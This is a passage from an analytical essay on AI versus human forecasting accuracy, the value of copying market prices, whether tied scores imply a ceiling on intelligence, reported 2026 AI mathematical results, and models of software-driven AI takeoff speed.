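In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. Metaculus tentatively suggests that adding more bots soon stops helping, while larger teams include weaker bots.

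Suppose each bot's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two bots have a correlation of 0.7, because the bots read the same news and often use the same models. The average of *N* bots then has an error variance of

0.7 + 0.3/*N*.

If each bot's error has a variance of 1 and any two bots' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the error variance of the average forecast is 0.73 for ten bots and 0.70 for 274. Adding 264 equally good bots to a team of ten would therefore improve the average very little. If those 264 have an error variance of 2 instead, the average of all 274 has an error variance of about 1.37, which is worse than one good bot alone. Taking the median, as Metaculus does on yes-or-no questions, protects a team against a few absurd forecasts, but not when most of the bots are weak.

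Combining forecasts takes almost no computation, but adding more of them made the team less accurate because they were all weighted equally. Someone who knew how good each bot was could give the weak ones little or no weight, and the extra forecasts would then not reduce accuracy.

### Copying the market price

Each ForecastBench market question comes with a recent market price, so an entrant could submit that price as its forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well this strategy would score. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the analysis uses public forecasts and ForecastBench's scoring rule, so others can repeat it.

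By 11 August 2026, 527 entries had at least 50 market questions with known outcomes. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Without a correction, about 13 entries would appear to beat the price by luck even if all 527 were exactly as accurate as the price.

The test was a little harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw one from ten days earlier. The older price was less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077). A forecaster who copied the older price would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. Dominus did not test how many of those gaps might be due to luck.

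Two entries beat the newer price before the correction. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the price's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it had come top, and the two analyses probably share many questions. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to Cassi, and some of its margin is probably luck.

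The institute ran its basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without it, their median score was 51.5, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With it, the median rose to 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse.

Good Judgment suspects that the top systems are also mostly restating market prices. It notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". However, copying prices can't fully explain Cassi's score, which was higher than copying alone would have produced. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned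 them in their reasoning.

### A price plus a base rate

Dataset questions have no market price for a forecaster to copy. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, therefore tested a rule that uses the market price for market questions and the base rate, which is how often similar questions from the same source turn out yes, for dataset questions. The rule needs no language model.

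Murphy compared it with four AI systems on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. One of the four was his own, which searches the web for up to ten steps and keeps a written summary of the evidence with a current probability. These are the scores on the Brier Index:

| Forecaster | Market | Dataset | Overall | Difference from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price plus base rate | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 | |
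| Murphy's system | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 | +3.4 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 | about +1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 | +1.4 |
| Foresight-32B | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 | −1.5 |

Grok and Foresight each answered only half of the questions, and the last column compares them with the rule on that half. Overall, only Murphy's system significantly beat the rule. Its advantage came mainly from dataset questions, where a search can find newer or more specific figures than a base rate. On market questions alone, no system significantly beat the price.

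Murphy's result calls for some caution because he designed both the winning system and the test, and ran the system after the events had happened. He tried to block later information, but a check found some in 1.5% of the search results. He also didn't correct for running multiple statistical tests. On the questions both systems answered, his system's lead over Grok could easily have been luck (p = 0.51).

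Averaging the system's answers from several runs on the same question made it more accurate. Murphy used five runs by default, and in a test without market prices or base rates, accuracy rose with the number of runs. Averaging helps because separate runs find different evidence, and it removes the part of the squared error that comes from variance between runs.

On one question, five runs had a standard deviation of 0.20, so averaging them gives a squared error 0.03 to 0.04 lower than that of a typical single run, whatever the outcome. Averaging helps little when the runs agree. On market questions, the written summary reduced the typical spread between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in his main system, from 0.094 to 0.030.

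Murphy also tried combining the runs by having another language model read the reasoning from all of them and make its own forecast. In preliminary tests, this did worse than the simple average.

### What a market price contains

Copying a market price is about as simple as a rule can be, because it uses a single cue and has no weights to estimate. But traders have already put a great deal of work into that price by reading the news, building models and betting against prices they think are wrong. Similarly, the forecaster who repeated the official flu figure relied on reports from doctors all over the country.

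A market price can be more accurate than a forecaster who is better than any of the traders. Suppose 100 traders estimate the chance of an event, and the price is the average of their estimates. Each trader is typically off by 20 percentage points, but their errors are independent, so the price is typically off by only 2. A skilled forecaster who is typically off by 5 points is four times as accurate as a trader, but would still do better to copy the price.

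Combining the forecaster's own estimate with the market price would be better still. The best mixture gives the forecaster's estimate a weight of about 14%, which reduces the typical error to 1.9 points. If the weight is more than about 28%, the mixture is worse than the price alone, and at 50% the typical error is 2.7 points. The basic models that saw the price and still scored lower than it did may have made a similar mistake, giving too much weight to their own reasoning.

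Real traders make many of the same mistakes, so real prices are less accurate than this. Prices also depend on some traders making their own forecasts. If every trader copied yesterday's price, it would stop reflecting new information and copying it would no longer be a good rule. The success of price-copying therefore shows that one more forecaster often adds little to the information already in the market price, but not that careful forecasting is useless or that the price's remaining error is irreducible.

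### What a tie could mean

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI and skilled people now score about the same because both are close to the best possible accuracy. Some older evidence is consistent with this. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. The margins may have been small because the simple models already captured most of what could be predicted.

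But we can't tell from a small improvement how much room is left. The percentages refer to root mean squared error. Suppose a simple model of sports results has a root mean squared error of 0.49, which is a Brier score of 0.240. A market that is 3% better has a Brier score of 0.226. The market has removed about 70% of the removable error if the irreducible error, measured as a Brier score, is 0.22, but about 10% if it is 0.10.

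Forecasts on prediction platforms also contain some errors that people could correct. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some consequential areas. Anyone who knows about such a bias can adjust for it. Even unbiased forecasts can still be uninformative. For example, giving every baseball team a 50% chance of winning matches how often teams win overall, but it doesn't help predict the result of any particular game.

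The scores may instead be level because AI is still improving and is only now passing people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best model's Brier score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025, when superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. Bots on Metaculus also improved quickly, and at least some could still do better with more computation. When Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings in spring 2026, all eight scored better at the higher setting. These were single-model bots below the top of the ranking, though, so the best systems may have less to gain.

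Or the contests may be too small to show a real difference. The summer result on Metaculus is compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either side. Based on the 57 market questions on ForecastBench, the superforecasters' true advantage over the market price could be anywhere from 0.002, which is trivial, to 0.035, which is large.

Comparisons based on few questions can also make one side look better than it is. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races and Polymarket 0.101, with one race still undecided when the company published. Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as an example, so a reliable lead over the market would matter here. But the superforecasters gave Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. Results in different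 states tend to move together, so these wins are closer to one correct forecast than to four independent ones.

A larger contest would at least show whether the tie is real. Based on the spread of scores in the spring FutureEval, Metaculus would need about 650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, and about 2,600 for the same chance of detecting a gap of 1 point. The new superforecaster round could also help if people and AI answer the same questions at the same time and some of the people work in teams.

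Even a precise tie between AI and people would not show whether both had reached a ceiling. Researchers could test this by giving several generations of models the same new questions and the same information. If scores kept improving after AI passed the best teams, people had not been at the limit. A plateau would support a ceiling, though every model might be missing the same thing. The change on Metaculus between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish a slowdown from chance (p = 0.784).

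Another test is to combine human and AI forecasts. If either set already made the best use of all the available information, no combination could be more accurate on average. So a combination that reliably beat both would show that the humans and the AI had each missed something the other had found. A combination that didn't help would prove little, as with the Fragile Families entries.

The most direct approach is to measure the irreducible error, which requires running the same situation many times. That is impossible with an election, but Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position, to study how well AI predicts the effects of a single change. Researchers could use the same replays to find the true probability of each outcome from a given position, and so the best score that any forecaster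 with that information could get. They could then see how close people and AI come to that limit in Freeciv, though real politics might be more or less predictable.

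## Does flat accuracy mean diminishing returns to intelligence?

When AI systems, professional forecasters and market prices all score about the same, it is tempting to conclude that being smarter has little left to offer. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. In some domains, simple rules do about as well as complex models.
2. Complex models stand in for greater intelligence.
3. So greater intelligence would add little in those domains.
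4. Those domains matter enough to limit what intelligence can achieve overall.

The contests on small data sets, portfolios and market prices support the opening claim, although it holds in fewer domains now than in 2000. The rest of the argument is much less well supported.

### More variables are not more intelligence

Adding a hundred variables to a regression makes it more complex but no better at solving problems in general. A more intelligent forecaster might instead look for one better input, such as the official flu figure or people's plans to have children, or pick a rule that suits the problem. Changes like these often make the model simpler.

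Intelligence can also improve an experiment without making the answer more accurate. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples, exactly one of which contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A cleverer technician mixes drops from half of the samples, tests the mixture, and repeats this with whichever half contains the virus until one sample is left, which takes ten tests. Both methods always find the right sample, so a comparison of accuracy would show no return to intelligence, even though the second method is about 50 times as fast.

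Returns to intelligence do stop there. In the worst case, a test with two possible results rules out no more than half of the remaining samples, so nobody, however intelligent, can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests.

Sometimes it is best to change the problem, as the farmer did by draining the field. A contest between forecasting methods can't measure the value of doing this, because the organisers fix the question in advance.

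Someone who believes in diminishing returns can answer that good ideas also run out. Once a forecaster has found the official flu figure, there may be no other discovery that improves the forecast as much. That could well be true of flu, but comparing regression with take-the-best doesn't provide evidence for it.

### What a small edge is worth

Even where intelligence improves nothing except accuracy, a tiny improvement can be worth a lot. Consider even-money bets, where the gambler either loses the stake or wins the same amount. Suppose a forecaster finds bets that win 52% of the time, while everyone else thinks the chance is 50%. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Correctly saying 52% gives

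0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496,

which is better by 0.0004. A forecasting contest would need about 10,000 independent questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, and a round of ForecastBench has 500.

Now suppose the forecaster stakes 4% of their current wealth each time, which is the share that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.04 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96. After 10,000 bets with the expected 5,200 wins, their wealth has grown by a factor of

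1.04^5,200 × 0.96^4,800 ≈ 3,000.

That is the typical result, but luck matters a lot. About one such forecaster in six would end up with less than 55 times their starting wealth, and about one in 44 would lose money overall.

Small gains in accuracy also add up when a task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Such gains are possible only when the mistakes are avoidable rather than due to chance.

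The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen applies the same reasoning to competition in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, arguing that small differences on individual tasks can have large consequences that can compound. For example, a player who wins 52% of rounds wins about 90% of 1,001-round matches. If the winner takes the whole prize, a slightly better player gets most of the reward on average.

But an edge over rivals lasts only until they catch up, and the 3,000-fold growth depends on the odds staying on offer. A bookmaker who pays 92p on a winning £1 stake, instead of £1, turns the 52% forecaster's profit into a small loss. In a prediction market, the forecaster's own bets push the price towards the true chance, and so do the bets of anyone with a similar method. Take a contract that pays 1 if an event happens, and suppose the true chance is always 52%. If the forecaster always stakes the share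 that makes wealth grow fastest, the typical results are as follows:

| Price of the contract | Growth of wealth over 10,000 bets |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 3,000-fold |
| 0.51 | 7.4-fold |
| 0.515 | 1.6-fold |
| 0.52 | none |

The growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the price and the true probability, so if the price moves halfway to the truth, the growth rate falls by about three quarters. Gwern's argument therefore works best for someone who stays ahead of the competition, and much less well if everybody buys the same AI.

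### Do AI traders beat the market?

Some founders of AI forecasting companies say they have found edges like this. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one founder claims that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio whose returns shouldn't depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. Both founders have a product to sell, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about their results.

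Even if the Kalshi claim is true, the founder doesn't expect to repeat the gain. Growing by the same factor again would take the account past $100 billion. He said that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him for the rest.

Astral Codex Ten doesn't attribute the profits mainly to better accuracy either, although it suggests the bots may be slightly ahead of the best people in finance. A person might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the odds, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week, so two forecasters with the same Brier score might earn very different amounts.

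AI traders have done less well in longer tests under controlled conditions. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues (2025) simulated trading strategies that use language models and had looked good over short periods on a few shares. When tested over two decades on more than 100 shares, the strategies' reported advantages shrank sharply. They were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell. The models are old by now, so we can't infer what a system from late 2026 could earn, but the results are a good reason to distrust seven months of profits.

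### The case for a ceiling

François Chollet argues that intelligence has a ceiling, and his argument doesn't depend on forecasting contests. In March 2026 posts quoted by Noahpinion, he wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". This follows from his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as an efficiency, because an efficiency can have a maximum. For example, an engine can't turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into motion.

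Suppose the best possible learner needs 80 practice games to master a new board game, and a clever person needs 100. Then no machine can cut the number of games by more than a fifth. But if the person plays one game an hour and the machine plays a thousand an hour, the person takes 100 hours and the machine takes about five minutes. Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get the same advantages from external tools.

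It is hard to say how close people are to the bound. Chollet says smart individuals aren't quite there yet. The usual theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, so nobody can measure the gap by running it alongside a person.

Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a post on a personal blog, disputes the claim about tools. People can consider only about seven things at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and will miss patterns that appear only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on interactions among many parts at once.

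Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem. This is weaker support, because the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern at all. People could still be close to the best possible learner on the problems that actually come up. AlphaFold doesn't clearly refute Chollet either. It learned from a huge collection of known protein structures, so by his definition its skill might come from data rather than a better conversion ratio. But it suggests that results can improve a lot even if the ratio is bounded.

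The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion also quotes, thinks superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". In his view, reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. It does this extremely well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where the gaps are well behaved and people can check the results. But he says that most of what matters comes from complex systems where the gaps aren't well behaved, and that a smarter reasoner doesn't produce new facts about those systems.

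The blood sample example partly answers Sosin. The cleverer technician still needed facts from the laboratory, but got them with about a fiftieth as many tests. However, even a perfect experimenter has to wait when each fact takes ten years to collect, as in a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* acknowledges these delays but still predicts large returns. Amodei lists several limits on what intelligence can do on its own: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. But he expects intelligence to find ways around some of them over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what once required trials on people. He forecasts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This roughly tenfold speed-up is far above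 the limit of 2.25 in Jones's example, where machines accounted for only a third of research spending.

### Copies, speed and data

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, suggested a year before Chollet's posts that people might already be close to the maximum in a few kinds of thinking, such as judgement and finding patterns in sparse data. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a film. Smith argues that AI could transform the economy even if it never gets much better than people at these kinds of thinking.

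One reason is that AI can be copied. The number of people depends on birth rates, while a company that wants more AI workers can build another data centre. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. Another company's AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. But if the three forecasters are about equally good, someone reading the news can now get a forecast that would otherwise mean paying a team tens of thousands of dollars and waiting for weeks.

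Copies help most when they work on different things. A thousand answers to one question may be hardly better than ten, as with the Metaculus bots, but this limit doesn't apply when each copy answers a different question.

Smith's second reason is that AI can collect know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of many small tricks spread among the employees. If a factory recorded everything its workers and machines did, an AI might learn such tricks and suggest small improvements to test. The AI would need to process an enormous amount of data quickly, but it wouldn't need to think better than the engineers.

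His third reason is more speculative. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of language without much success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding those laws. Smith thinks that economics, politics or turbulent air might also follow "cloud laws", which are regular enough for a machine to use but too complicated for a person to grasp. But language models learned from a vast amount of text. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had only 2,121 families to learn from, and there have been only a few dozen US presidential elections. Even if politics follows cloud laws, there may be too little data to learn them.

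These arguments challenge the idea that Chollet's bound would limit real-world results, but they mostly do not refute the bound itself. They also make a tie in accuracy harder to interpret, because a Brier score doesn't measure speed, price or the number of questions answered.

### Does ability stop paying off among people?

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) found no threshold above which higher ability scores stopped being useful, although popular books sometimes put one at an IQ of about 120. The paper compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Most of the relationships were either linear or close to zero, and fitting curves instead of straight lines explained only about 0.1% more of the variation on average.

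A Swedish study seems to contradict this. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, 2023) covers about 59,000 men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Their average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than men who earned slightly less.

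But the Swedish study measures how able high earners are, which is different from how much able people earn. Suppose half of all workers are very able and earn €60,000, while the others earn €40,000. But one worker in a thousand from each group inherits a €1 million job in a family firm. Everyone on €60,000 is very able, but only half of those on €1 million are. Yet for almost everybody, being very able is worth an extra €20,000. Keuschnigg and colleagues think that family background and early advantages matter a lot at the top, which is consistent with this example.

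So neither study shows that the benefits of ability level off for people. Neither shows that ability caused the better outcomes either, since a comfortable childhood could improve both test scores and careers. Higher pay may also come partly from beating other applicants to the same job, so making everyone cleverer might raise pay by less. And even if the relationship between ability and outcomes is linear across the human range, it might not be beyond it.

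### Where answers are cheap to check

It takes years to check an election forecaster, because luck averages out only over many elections. But a proof can take a day to check if someone writes it in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer verify every step.

With a checker, a small gain in accuracy per attempt can greatly raise the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once. A better model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt is only about 0.1 percentage points more accurate on single attempts, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 is 99.3%. The checker rejects the thousands of failed attempts using almost no computation.

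A recent example shows how far this can go. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Open No More* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, says theoretical computer science progressed more that day than in the previous three decades. It also says the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received.

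On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

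The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after its release. Nobody could read that much in a day, but certification didn't require anyone to read it all. As the communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent programs checked the proof itself.

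In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that wherever people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Mathematicians had failed for decades to prove some of these theorems, so their lack of progress was poor evidence that they had reached a limit. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from intelligence, though, because the models also made far more attempts than a person could, and Alpöge is an expert who knew what to ask for.

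Success in mathematics doesn't make elections more predictable, but it weakens the idea that unpredictable domains limit all the others, because discoveries in one domain can make forecasts in another less important. For example, nobody can predict which children will catch measles next year, but that matters much less where nearly every child is vaccinated. Testing a vaccine is slower than checking a proof because a trial needs volunteers, money and time. The bottlenecks Amodei lists may therefore slow AI progress in medicine more than progress on problems like the Riemann hypothesis.

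### Ceilings that people assumed and one that AI proved

Another argument for a ceiling comes from the theory of computation. Many problems in planning, scheduling and design seem to need a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size. If so, even an enormous increase in computing power would let an AI handle only slightly larger problems. Gwern wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* mainly to answer this argument. The essay argues, among other things, that such results are often about worst cases or exact answers, while someone planning deliveries needs only a good answer to an ordinary case.

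In October 2026 it turned out that one of the main assumptions behind such arguments was false. The problem 3-SAT asks whether any choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three of them. Trying every combination can take 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that the best method must still take 2^*cn* steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method that takes about

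2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published another refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the example of finding a group of *k* points in a network that are all connected to one another. The hypothesis implied that the obvious method, trying every group, was essentially the best possible. That might still be true, but the argument for it fails because the hypothesis is false.

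In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch listed reasons why experts accepted several similar conjectures. One was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which he said "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". The same caution applies to ties between forecasters.

The refutation has little practical value so far. With the constants left out and logarithms in base 2, the fraction in the formula is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, which saves nothing. It falls to 0.66 only when there are 2^100 variables. The actual algorithm is much worse, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Computational Complexity adds that the method offers nothing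 new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

So the October result removed an assumed limit without producing a faster program. The practical limits were already looser than the theory suggested. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the existing programs for such problems. He also says that, apart from codebreaking, we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP, a far stronger result that would make every problem with quickly checkable answers efficiently solvable.

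Matrix multiplication shows both a false ceiling and a real one. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps, and mathematicians have long tried to lower the exponent. The record was 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.37117 by August 2026, an improvement of about 0.004 in 36 years. A graph of those records would have looked like a clear case of diminishing returns. In October, OpenAI's AI lowered the exponent to 2.25, an improvement about 28 times as large as that of the previous 36 years.

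Then in November the AI proved a lower limit. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that any method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so no amount of intelligence will lower the exponent for methods of that kind. Gasarch writes that he would have started to believe in 2.25 if nobody had improved on it for 35 days, and that it had never occurred to him that anyone might prove it. The proof doesn't cover methods that work directly on the individual bits of the numbers. He says the "good money" is on the same limit holding there too and on a proof taking a long time, but he suggests that one could come within weeks.

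## What follows for arguments about rapid AI takeoff

Arguments about takeoff often treat two curves as one. The first shows how much AI improves as people or machines do more research on it. The second shows how much more AI can achieve in the outside world as it becomes more capable. Either curve can be steep while the other is nearly flat. For example, a company's AI might double its skill at designing AI every month and still forecast flu hardly better than someone who repeats last week's official figure.

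Most of the evidence about simple heuristics comes from the outside world, from share prices, shop sales, elections and children's lives, where data are scarce or chance plays a large part. It gives some reason to doubt that a highly intelligent AI could predict the distant future, but much less reason to doubt that AI could speed up its own development.

The opposite mistake is to assume that fast progress inside an AI company will soon transform everything outside it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an essay on this by JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. They argue that predictions of nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard such things are to build.

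### Good's argument

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI's improvements to itself add to its ability to make further improvements.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one.

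Self-improvement could likewise stall if each equal step in ability takes exponentially more computing power. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one would. If the returns to self-improvement are slightly above break-even, AI would speed up growth gradually, as new technology has long done in the world economy. If they are far above break-even, an AI could improve itself so fast that no one else could keep up.

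Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for high returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently didn't become exponentially harder. Yudkowsky admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection and engineers also search in very different ways, so a step that was easy for one could be hard for the other.

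Once growth is above break-even, its speed depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round adds. In the Chicago pile, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons came from atoms that broke up slowly. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research has delays too. With equal gains per round, progress will be much slower if each round includes a three-month training run than if each round takes a day.

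### Is designing AI like playing chess?

A 2018 post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, challenges Good's "unquestionably". Over more than 30 years, computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs rose in a roughly straight line. The post asks what would happen if designing AI were similar. Suppose that an AI's intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm:

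d*I*/d*T* = log *I*.

The AI then keeps improving itself forever, but its intelligence does not explode. After a long time *T*, its intelligence is roughly *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. Going from 100 to 200 takes 20 units of time, and going from 200 to 400 takes 35. At much higher levels, each doubling takes almost twice as long as the one before.

However, the chess evidence depends on the scale used to measure skill, since the same progress looks exponential on the other scale Ord described. Nobody knows which scale better describes the skill that matters for designing the next AI. The model therefore shows that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, which is the post's main point, but it isn't much evidence that growth will be slow.

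### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Researchers now usually avoid measuring intelligence directly. They measure the level of AI software, *S*, by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If better algorithms or data halve the computing power needed, *S* has doubled. The usual model links it to *R*, the total amount of research done so far:

*S* = *R*^*r*.

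The parameter *r* is the return to software research. If doubling all past research doubles the software level, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples the level, *r* is 2.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to *S*. To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one. But the research also goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

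2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the previous one. If *r* is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter. If the first takes six months, the results are as follows:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

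Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. The Princeton model behaves much like the first row, with an *r* of about 0.5. At an *r* of 1.2, the time per doubling would shrink to zero after about 4.6 years. That can't happen, so the formula can hold only until *r* falls or the software gets close to the best possible.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates also fall on both sides of 1, and they warn that the data on research effort and its results are poor.

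In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two errors in estimates of *r* that work in opposite directions. Some estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is now about tenfold. Because *r* compares growth rates, correcting this error alone roughly doubles *r* (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

But much of the measured improvement may come from bigger training runs. Some inventions save more computing power in larger models. In one experiment, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. Extrapolating to the size of recent frontier models gives a factor of more than 20,000. A company that invented nothing but kept making its training runs bigger would therefore seem to make rapid software progress, and a researcher who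 credited all of that progress to research effort would overestimate *r*.

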